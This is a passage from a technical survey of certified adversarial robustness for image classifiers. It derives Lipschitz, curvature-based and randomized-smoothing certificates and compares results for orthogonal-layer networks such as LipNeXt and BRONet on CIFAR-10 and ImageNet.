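|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest within training set | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest from test to training set | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
| Usual attack size | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. In all four datasets, the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the usual attack size, so the perturbation balls around them do not overlap. For CIFAR-10, r could be as large as 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

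The classifier that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues construct gives each class i the score

Fᵢ(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r.

(The paper omits the minus sign and chooses the class with the smallest value.) Moving x changes its distance to any class by no more than the distance moved, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An input that belongs to class c has F_c = 0, and every other score is −2 or lower, so the margin is at least 2. The margin's Lipschitz constant is at most 2/r, so every such input is correctly classified with a certified radius of at least 2 ÷ (2/r) = r. The paper states the result for local Lipschitz constants, but the argument also applies to the global constant.

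This does not contradict the limit of Bubeck and Sellke. If the classes never overlap, the input determines the label, so σ² is zero and their third premise fails. The distance classifier also has to store n images with d values each to compute its scores from a training set. That is nd numbers, the same count at which their formula permits a constant of fixed size.

Finding such a function from limited data is harder. The construction uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but a training set contains only some of them, so a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the training methods that gave the most robust networks also made them the least steep around the data. These networks were much more accurate on training images than on test images, with and without attacks.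 Adding dropout narrowed this gap.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal. Brau and colleagues cite its finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

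## Whether trained networks behave as beta-smooth functions

The quadratic certificate uses the gradient at the input and a bound, β, on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. Its usefulness therefore depends on how far the input can move before a trained network's gradient changes much.

### Linear regions of ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. The inputs that share one pattern of active units form a linear region, a convex shape with flat sides. The gradient of every margin is constant inside a region, so β is zero there. The gradient can jump at the region's edge, where a unit switches, so β is not finite on a ball that contains such a jump.

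*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) turned this into a certificate. Inside a region, the value z entering a hidden unit is a linear function of the input, so that unit would switch at a distance of |z|/‖∇z‖\*. The smallest such distance over all hidden units, d_B, is the distance to the region's edge. The smallest value of m/‖g‖ over all rival classes, d_D, is the distance to the decision boundary if the network stays linear.

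- If d_B is smaller, the prediction holds up to d_B.
- If d_D is smaller, the network is still linear when it reaches the boundary, so d_D is the exact distance.

The earlier margin, 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.05), has its boundary at x = 0.15. At x = 0 the gradient is zero and d_D is infinite, but the ReLU creates a crease at x = 0.05, so the certified radius is 0.05. At x = 0.12 the margin is 0.3 and the slope is −10, so the boundary is 0.03 away. The crease is 0.07 away, so the certified radius is 0.03, the true distance to the boundary.

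Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derived the same distance to the edge for Euclidean perturbations and scaled the method to residual networks on colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. They wanted stable gradients because many explanations of a network's predictions rely on them. They note that a stable gradient can still be large, so the decision boundary may still be close. They considered the max norm intractable because its ball has exponentially many corners to check, but the dual-norm formula of Croce and colleagues gives the distance without checking them.

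Croce and colleagues found that the linear regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees. One reason is the large number of units. If the distances from an input to the creases of N units are distributed like the absolute values of a standard normal variable, the nearest crease is about 1.25/N away on average. With 1,024 units, that distance is about 0.0012.

They therefore trained networks to push both the region's edge and the decision boundary away from each training point. On some datasets, this gave the exact distance to the boundary for up to 99% of test points. Pushing away only the decision boundary was not enough to prove good bounds. The larger regions also helped other verifiers, which work best when few units can switch. Adversarial training alone often produced networks for which the verifiers could prove nothing useful.

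### Kinks that look smooth from a distance

The gradient at a point can remain useful outside the linear region containing that point, even if the region is small. In a wide network, each unit may contribute so little that crossing from one region into the next barely changes the gradient.

For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can imitate the curve x²/2 on an interval by joining points on it, 0.01 apart, with straight lines. Its slope is a staircase that rises by 0.01 at every kink. A finite-difference quotient measures how fast the slope changes over a step h:

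|m′(x + h) − m′(x)| / h.

With h = 1, the quotient is always within 0.01 of 1, which is the second derivative of the original curve. With h = 0.001, the quotient is 10 at the one in ten positions where the step crosses a kink, and 0 at the rest. As h shrinks further, the quotient for steps that cross a kink grows without limit.

A certificate can tolerate such kinks. Suppose the gradient at x + δ differs from g by at most β‖δ‖ + J for every δ in the ball, where J is an allowance for jumps. The integration behind the quadratic certificate then gives

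m(x + δ) ≥ m − (‖g‖ + J)r − βr²/2

for a perturbation of size r. Replacing ‖g‖ by ‖g‖ + J in the formula for the radius keeps it sound. In the example, β = 1 and J = 0.01 are valid everywhere.

Measured quotients do not prove such a bound, because each compares only two points. The margin

1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.10) + 200·ReLU(x − 0.12) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.14)

has slope zero at x = 0 and at x = 0.2, so a step of h = 0.2 gives a quotient of zero. Between those points the margin falls to −1, and it first reaches the decision boundary at 0.11.

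The exact second derivative at the input can mislead in the same way, even in a smooth network. For the margin 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) at (3, 3), the curvature at the input is 0.039. Using it as β in the quadratic formula gives a radius of 11.8, but the boundary is 3.55 away. Mustafa and colleagues make this substitution when they train networks, assuming that the curvature at a training image is close to the maximum over the ball. The approximation is workable for a training penalty, but a certificate requires the actual maximum.

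### Smooth activations in many layers

Replacing ReLU with GELU or another smooth activation makes β finite on any bounded region, but does not keep it small. Consider a chain of identical units, each computing 4·GELU(z). At z = 0 a unit has output 0, slope 2 and second derivative 3.19. Because each unit passes on a zero, every unit in the chain operates at that same point. After K units the second derivative is exactly

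3.19 × 2^(K−1) × (2^K − 1).

The second derivative at zero is 3.19 for one unit, about 1,580 for five and 1.67 million for ten. These are exact values, so a tighter proof could not lower them. If each unit computes 2·GELU(z) instead, its slope at zero is 1, and the second derivative for ten units is only 16. The rapid growth comes from slopes above 1, as in the earlier composition rule.

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) describes this growth relative to the slope. For a chain of one-dimensional functions, the second derivative divided by the slope is at most a sum over the layers, where each term is the layer's own ratio times the slopes of all earlier layers. In the ten-unit chain, this gives 1.596 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) ≈ 1,630, which is also the true value. The paper's printed formula mistakenly multiplies each term by the layer's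 own slope as well, which makes the bound too small when that slope is below 1.

Entesari and colleagues assume in their layer-by-layer bounds that activations never decrease. GELU decreases for some negative inputs, so a program that computes these bounds for GELU has to allow slopes from −0.13 to 1.13.

### Curvature of the loss and curvature of the scores

Most published measurements concern the curvature of the training loss, which, as explained earlier, can be much higher or lower than the curvature of the margin. With two classes, if p is the probability that the network gives the correct class, then

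∇²(loss) = p(1 − p)·ggᵀ − (1 − p)·∇²m.

Halving the margin's gradient while holding p fixed divides the first term by four, and both terms approach zero as p approaches 1. Loss curvature may therefore drop because gradients shrink or confidence rises, so a drop alone does not show that the scores became more linear.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They used finite differences to estimate the eigenvalues of the loss's second derivative with respect to the input at 100 random test images. They kept the step size fixed because the exact second derivative of a ReLU network's scores is zero at almost every input. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and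 fine-tuning greatly reduced them.

Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network show the same change. The table gives accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps while staying within that limit.

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 1 step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
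| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

In the original network, the gradient at the image was often unreliable for finding an attack, and the attack had to recompute it along the way. After fine-tuning, a one-step attack was almost as effective as a twenty-step attack.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the error of the tangent plane directly. Their local linearity measure, γ, is the largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane at x, over all perturbations within a max-norm ball:

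γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x)|.

In wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel, γ was of order 10 when training used one or two attack steps per image and of order 0.1 when it used four or more.

These figures imply a lower bound on β. If the loss is β-smooth, γ cannot exceed βε²/2, so β must be at least 2γ/ε². For pixel values between 0 and 1, that is roughly 20,000 for γ = 10 and 200 for γ = 0.1. The true β could be larger, because Qin and colleagues searched for the maximum with a 50-step attack that could have missed a larger gap. Both values also describe the smoothness of the loss, not of the margin.

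They then trained networks with a penalty on γ. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 56.4% under a weak attack to 52.8% under their strongest one. For a comparable adversarially trained network, it fell from 57.9% to 49.8%. Weak attacks thus overestimated robustness by less for the more linear network.

### Separating curvature from steepness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. They fine-tuned a network without adversarial examples, using a penalty called CURE on how much the loss gradient changes over a short step. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255 rose from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For a larger network, neither longer attacks nor a gradient-free attack reduced accuracy much further. They concluded that reduced curvature is a driving cause of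 the robustness.

Measurements by Srinivas and colleagues suggest that smaller gradients account for much of the robustness. They defined normalized curvature as the spectral norm of the loss's second derivative divided by the norm of its gradient. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 test images, with accuracy under attacks of Euclidean size 0.1. Accuracy on unaltered images was between 76% and 78% in every case. The standard network used a very sharp softplus, which resembles ReLU but has a second derivative.

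| Training | Gradient norm of the loss | Normalized curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.66 | 270.89 | 37.55% |
| Low-curvature design and penalty | 22.04 | 69.50 | 39.72% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.86 | 89.47 | 61.06% |
| Low-curvature design and both penalties | 9.87 | 25.30 | 63.36% |
| CURE | 8.86 | 116.31 | 61.28% |
| Adversarial training | 7.99 | 63.79 | 64.70% |

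Reducing normalized curvature by three-quarters without reducing the gradient added about 2 percentage points of accuracy under attack, while penalizing the gradient added more than 23. CURE reduced the gradient as much as the gradient penalty did and gave almost the same accuracy, so its results do not show that lower curvature caused the gain.

Curvature matters more for larger perturbations, as expected from the r² term in the quadratic bound. Adding the low-curvature method to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points against attacks of size 0.05 and by 4.6 against attacks of size 0.2.

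Normalized curvature still depends partly on steepness. In the two-class formula, dividing by the loss's gradient norm cancels the factor 1 − p, but a perfectly linear margin still has a normalized curvature of p‖g‖. This may be why the gradient penalty also lowered the normalized curvature. Srinivas and colleagues found that the loss's gradients and second derivatives were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the standard network's normalized curvature differed by only 2.5%. The cancellation may explain this difference, because networks are usually more confident on their training images, and the factor 1 − p makes the loss flatter there.

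The normalized curvature also suggests roughly how far from an image the gradient can be trusted. If the curvature at the image stayed the same nearby, the gradient could change by its own length over a distance of one divided by the normalized curvature. That distance is about 0.004 for the standard network, 0.016 after adversarial training and 0.04 with both penalties, all below the smallest attack size tested, 0.05. The estimate is too low where the curvature comes from a narrow kink, because the gradient then changes quickly only over a short distance.

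### Predicting the effect of random noise

A linear approximation can also predict how often random noise changes a prediction. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, estimate the share of noisy copies of an input that keep its label. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, their simplest estimate is

Φ(m / (σ‖g‖)),

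where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With more classes, they use a multivariate normal distribution to avoid counting a noisy copy twice when it crosses several boundaries.

The estimate is exact for a linear margin. But for the margin 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) at (1, 0.5), it predicts that noise with σ = 0.5 changes the class in 0.03% of copies, while the true share is about 1.3%. With σ = 1, it predicts 4.2%, and the true share is about 13.5%.

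Han and colleagues' second estimator first averages the margins and their gradients over a few noisy copies, which gives a linear approximation for the whole range of the noise. They compared both estimators with a direct count over 10,000 noisy copies. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both became less accurate as σ grew, and the averaged version was slightly better. Penalizing the gradient norm during training kept the averaged estimator accurate at larger values of σ, which Han and colleagues attribute to greater local linearity. For 50 images on a graphics processor, the direct count took 20 minutes, the simple estimator 2 seconds and the averaged one 6 seconds.

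Accuracy under random noise does not mean that the gradient is reliable against an attacker. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has a Euclidean length of about 5.5, but its component along any one direction is typically only about 0.1. If only a few of the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues are large, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for the loss, random noise barely moves the input in the directions where the gradient changes fastest, whereas an attacker can choose those directions.

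### Small gradients with high curvature around them

As the earlier tanh examples showed, a small gradient at the input can make a network look more robust than it is. Suppose the margin is 1 at the input, with a gradient norm of 0.1 and β = 1,000. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 10, but the quadratic certificate guarantees a radius of only 0.045. With the same margin, a gradient norm of 5 and β = 1, the certified radius is 0.196, more than four times as large even though the gradient is 50 times steeper.

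According to *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), the rule of thumb that gradients should be small inspired several proposed defences that later turned out to rely on gradient masking.

Adversarial training with a single attack step can cause masking without a small gradient. The attack tests only one altered version of each image, found by following the gradient. Training can lower the loss at that point by curving the loss surface, without protecting the rest of the ball. This fits the large values of γ that Qin and colleagues measured after training with one or two steps.

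In Gomes's tests, the network that failed completely under AutoAttack had been trained on fast gradient sign attacks of up to 16/255 per pixel. It correctly classified 71% of unaltered images and 88.5% of images altered by that attack, so altering images along the gradient made the network more accurate. Gomes expected masked networks to have larger gradients on average. Neither a large nor a small gradient norm is enough to rule out masking.

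### Random networks, where smoothness helps the attacker

A gradient that changes slowly can also make a network easier to attack. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for untrained networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x),

where the sign of f determines the class and ψ is the activation. Each of the k weight vectors wᵢ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The input has d values and length √d. With high probability, |f(x)| is at most of order 1 and the gradient norm is of order 1. If the activation is smooth, the second derivative has norm of order at most 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, throughout a large region.

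The gradient therefore stays almost constant until the distance moved approaches √d, but changing the sign of f takes a step of only constant length. Suppose an attacker takes a step along the gradient that would change the output by η if f were linear. Bubeck and colleagues show that the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient during the step. If the gradient changes by less than half its length, a step with η = −2f(x) must flip the sign.

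For these networks, κ, which compares the possible change in the gradient with the gradient itself, is of order at most 1/√d. When d is large, this is far below ½, the limit for an attack certificate. Ignoring constants, the perturbation is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 values.

Bubeck and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ReLU. Because ReLU lacks a usable second derivative, they bound the difference between gradients directly, and they treat very short distances separately because the kinks matter there. Each kink changes the gradient by only about 1/√k, so a wide random network is nearly smooth at larger scales. The ReLU theorem requires somewhat more units than inputs, and both theorems require the width to grow more slowly than exponentially with d.

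The guarantees apply only when the network is large enough. For a tanh network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, the explicit constants in the proof give an upper bound of 1.3, at 90% confidence, on how much the gradient can change within a distance of 1. The gradient is typically shorter than 1, so the proof does not guarantee a successful attack on a network of that size.

Ordinary trained networks can be vulnerable to attack without being this smooth. One example is the original ResNet-18, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked with repeated gradient steps.

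## Networks for which the assumptions hold by construction

Bounding L or β after training often gives a constant too large to use, so an alternative is to fix the constant in advance. A 1-Lipschitz network uses only layers that cannot increase the distance between inputs. Randomized smoothing averages a network's scores over noise added to the input, which bounds both L and β for the averaged scores, whatever the original network.

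### Layers that preserve length

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz, because the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes each layer 1-Lipschitz, but the bound for the whole network can still be loose. In the earlier pair of misaligned layers, after this division the first layer scales the two directions by 1 and 0.125, and the second scales them by 0.125 and 1. The network's true constant is therefore 0.125, but the bound is 1, so the certified radius is eight times smaller than the true constant would allow.

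Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means that multiplying a vector by W preserves its length. Since W shrinks no direction, misalignment cannot occur. Brau and colleagues divide the methods for building orthogonal layers into three groups.

The first method is a penalty that Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017. The penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, added to the training loss. With the right step size, one gradient step on the penalty changes each singular value s (the factor by which W stretches one of its principal directions) to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. But every step on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and there is time for only a few corrections, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal.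 If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm of 1.01, the network's Lipschitz constant can be as high as 1.37. A certifier that assumed a constant of 1 would then overstate the radius by up to 37%.

The second is a parameterization. The optimizer adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer applies a matrix computed from θ that is always 1-Lipschitz. One such formula is

W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

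Suppose θ has rows (3, 0.2) and (1, −2). Then A = θ − θᵀ has rows (0, −0.8) and (0.8, 0), and exp(A) has rows (0.697, −0.717) and (0.717, 0.697), which is a rotation by 0.8 radians. Any other 2 × 2 matrix θ also gives a rotation, by an angle that depends on θ, so training can change θ freely and exp(A) stays orthogonal. The same holds for square matrices of any size because Aᵀ = −A, so exp(A)ᵀ·exp(A) = exp(−A)·exp(A) = I.

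Other formulas give matrices that are 1-Lipschitz but not quite orthogonal. The AOL layer divides each column of θ by a number computed from θᵀθ. If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the division changes its singular values from 1.62 and 0.62 to 1 and 0.41.

Making a convolutional layer orthogonal takes more steps. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the formula can make each of these matrices orthogonal. The network then has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse in every such layer, even after training.

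### An optimizer that stays on orthogonal matrices

The third method starts with an orthogonal W and changes only how the optimizer updates it. An ordinary step adds a matrix to W and destroys orthogonality. The modified step multiplies W by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, computed from the gradient. The condition on A makes exp(A) orthogonal, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W still meets the constraint.

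*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this method to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but the steps in large networks are small, so Hu et al. cut the series off early, keeping only I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05. For a rotation by a small angle a, this shortened series stretches lengths by √(1 + a⁴/4), an error of at most 2 parts in 10 million at that threshold. Because the errors build up over many steps, Hu et al. replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

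The optimizer works on square matrices but not on convolutions, so LipNeXt doesn't use any convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring positions, it moves some channels of the image one position up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues justify these shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image and may flip its sign.

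The theorem holds only if the image is large enough compared with the filter, a condition the paper omits. It is enough for the image to be at least twice as wide and twice as high as the filter. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths. Removing the shifts lowered LipNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

### A known L without a finite beta

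ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases differences between negative inputs. Most 1-Lipschitz networks use activations that avoid this. Some sort their inputs in small groups, for example by replacing each pair with its larger value followed by its smaller one. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Sorting and taking absolute values are closely related, because sorting a pair is the same as rotating it by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. LipNeXt calls its activation β-Abs, where β is the share of channels that receive the absolute value, not the smoothness constant.

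Like ReLU, these activations have kinks. The absolute value has one at zero, and sorting has one wherever two inputs are equal. The network therefore has no finite β, but its Lipschitz constant L is known, and the certificate m/L does not depend on β.

Even a finite β would not help such a network. In one built only from orthogonal matrices and these activations, followed by a linear last layer with weights w_c and wⱼ for two classes, every step before the last layer preserves the length of a small change wherever the activations are differentiable. The margin's gradient norm is therefore ‖w_c − wⱼ‖₂ at almost every input. This equals L, so no positive β can improve on m/L. The quadratic certificate could help in 1-Lipschitz networks with smooth activations that shrink some differences.

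### Losses that enlarge the margin

A known Lipschitz constant guarantees a valid certificate, but the certified radius may be close to zero. If the score vector has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm, the certified radius is m/√2, where m is the margin between the top two scores, so training has to enlarge m.

The simplest loss for this is max(0, √2·ε − m), where ε is the radius to be certified and m is the margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. For ε = 0.5, the loss is positive when the margin is below about 0.707 and zero otherwise.

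Another loss subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t and applies cross-entropy. With two classes, a margin of 1 and ε = 0.5, the subtraction leaves the correct class ahead by 0.293. At t = 0.1, the correct class has a probability of 0.95, so increasing the margin on this image can reduce the loss only slightly. At t = 1, the probability is only 0.57, so training continues to increase the margin. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

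GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up class's score plus √2·ε. The network certifies an image at radius ε exactly when this extra class does not have the highest score, so training with ordinary cross-entropy that includes the extra class optimizes directly for certification. LipNeXt uses EMMA, a later version that adapts the required margin to whichever competing class is close. The loss for BRONet, a convolutional network built from orthogonal layers, gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, so training concentrates on the others.

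### Clean and certified accuracy

The table gives results that Hu and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at three Euclidean radii (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). The last two networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
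| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size, LipNeXt and BRONet differ by at most 3.4 percentage points in clean or certified accuracy. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size without more data improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Adding generated images raised clean accuracy and certified accuracy at every radius. Among networks trained without generated images, the AOL network has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius but the lowest clean accuracy.

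For ImageNet, they trained a separate LipNeXt for each of two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

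At the smaller radius, LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of the BRONet that used generated images, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. Its lead is larger at radius 1, but the only other network listed there is much smaller. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width did not improve it.

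The loss of accuracy from the constraint is clearest on ImageNet, where training the same 2-billion-parameter design for radius 1 instead of 0.14 reduced clean accuracy by 16 percentage points. Randomized smoothing works with unconstrained networks. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) used it to reach a clean accuracy of 80.7% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 53.9% at radius 1, more than twice LipNeXt's. The comparison is not exact, because the smoothing guarantees are probabilistic, the paper chose the best noise level for each radius, and its classifier includes a separate denoising network.

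On CIFAR-10, the gap is much smaller. The smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.5%, lower than the largest LipNeXt's, and a certified accuracy of 60.2% at radius 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

The lost accuracy may be avoidable in theory. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and colleagues that suitably constrained networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired. That proof covers the max norm and does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. Stacks of ReLU layers with the same constraint cannot represent |x| without shrinking gradients somewhere. But Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and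 bounded region. The question is still open for functions with several outputs.

One network per class would be enough to approximate the earlier distance-based classifier for well-separated classes.

### Constants for noise-averaged scores

To find the constants that randomized smoothing guarantees, let h be the base network's score for one class, with values between 0 and 1. It can be a probability, or a vote that equals 1 if the network picks the class and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score is

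p(x) = the average of h(x + e),

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Moving x shifts the centre of the Gaussian, so we can differentiate the Gaussian's density and leave h alone. For a direction v of length 1, let z = v·e/σ, which is a standard normal variable. Then

- slope of p along v = (1/σ) × average of z·h(x + e)
- second derivative of p along v = (1/σ²) × average of (z² − 1)·h(x + e).

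No derivative of h appears, so h need not be differentiable or even continuous. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues prove in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that p has derivatives of every order.

To find the steepest possible slope, choose h to make the first average as large as possible. The best choice is h = 1 where z is positive and h = 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/√(2π). The smoothed score therefore has the Lipschitz constant

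L = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.399/σ.

The second average is largest if h = 1 where z² exceeds 1 and h = 0 elsewhere. Since (z² − 1)φ(z) is the derivative of −zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, each tail contributes φ(1) ≈ 0.242. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the same size with a negative sign. Hence

β = 2φ(1)/σ² ≈ 0.484/σ².

For σ = 0.5, L is about 0.80 and β about 1.94. No smaller constants hold for every base network, because the choices of h in the two calculations attain these bounds. If the scores given by h span an interval of width w, both constants are w times as large, so they cannot be computed for logits without known limits.

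Published constants are larger or require an extra assumption. In 2019, Salman and colleagues proved a Lipschitz constant twice as large as the 0.399/σ calculated above. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues also obtained 0.399/σ, but they assumed that the base network is Lipschitz with some finite constant, which the calculation above does not need. For β, the bound of 1/σ² from Singla and Feizi is about twice as large as 0.484/σ², and the bound of 2/σ² from Yang, Li and colleagues is about four times as large.

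### Why the inverse-normal scale certifies more

Suppose there are two classes, σ = 0.5, and the winning class gets a share p = 0.9 of the vote. The prediction holds while p stays above 0.5, so p can fall by 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by the Lipschitz constant L = 0.798 gives a certified radius of about 0.50.

The standard certificate of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.64 from the same vote. It is larger because p can have its steepest slope only when the vote is evenly split. If 90% of the noisy copies already vote for one class, the choice h = 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half is impossible. For a given p, the steepest possible slope is

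φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.351, less than half the global limit.

The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) takes this into account at every vote. By the chain rule, its gradient is ∇p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the gradient norm is at most 1/σ everywhere. The function is zero when p = 0.5, so dividing its value by its Lipschitz constant gives the radius

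r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

This is still a Lipschitz certificate, applied to a rescaled score. The gap between the plain and rescaled bounds grows with confidence. At p = 0.99, the plain bound gives 0.61 and the rescaled one 1.16. The plain bound cannot exceed 1.25σ, because p cannot fall by more than 0.5, while σ·Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. Using β on the original scale still leaves a ceiling, since the quadratic certificate is at most 1.44σ even when the gradient is zero.

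Cohen and colleagues prove that no certificate that uses only the vote shares can exceed r. For any perturbation longer than r, there is a linear base classifier with the same vote shares at x but a different smoothed prediction at the perturbed input.

### Adding the gradient of the smoothed score

A certificate that also uses the gradient of p can rule out that linear classifier whenever the measured gradient is smaller than the linear classifier's would be. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derived the largest certificate possible given p and ‖∇p‖, and Mohapatra and colleagues independently found the same one.

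In the worst case, the base network assigns the winning class to a slab between two parallel boundaries, with the wrong class on both sides. Measure the distance from x in units of σ along the direction of attack, and let the slab run from a to b. A perturbation of size r leaves the winning class with the share

Φ(b − r/σ) − Φ(a − r/σ).

The vote and the gradient at x determine a and b, and the certified radius is the r at which the share falls to 0.5. The table shows the result for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, alongside the quadratic certificate with β = 0.484/σ².

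| Gradient norm of p at the input | Plain Lipschitz | Quadratic, using β | Inverse-normal | Inverse-normal plus gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.351 (the maximum) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.175 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Even a zero gradient adds only 28% in this example, because it does not show that the wrong class surrounds x evenly. The gradient can also be zero when the 10% of wrong votes lie in two opposite regions, with half of them in the direction of the attack. The certificate is tight, so no other method using the same two numbers can gain more, and Levine and colleagues therefore describe their result as negative.

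Having to estimate the gradient reduces the gain. The certificate requires an upper bound on ‖∇p‖ that holds with high probability, and the number of noisy copies Levine and colleagues' estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of input values. Even on MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, they saw no significant improvement with fewer than 10 million copies.

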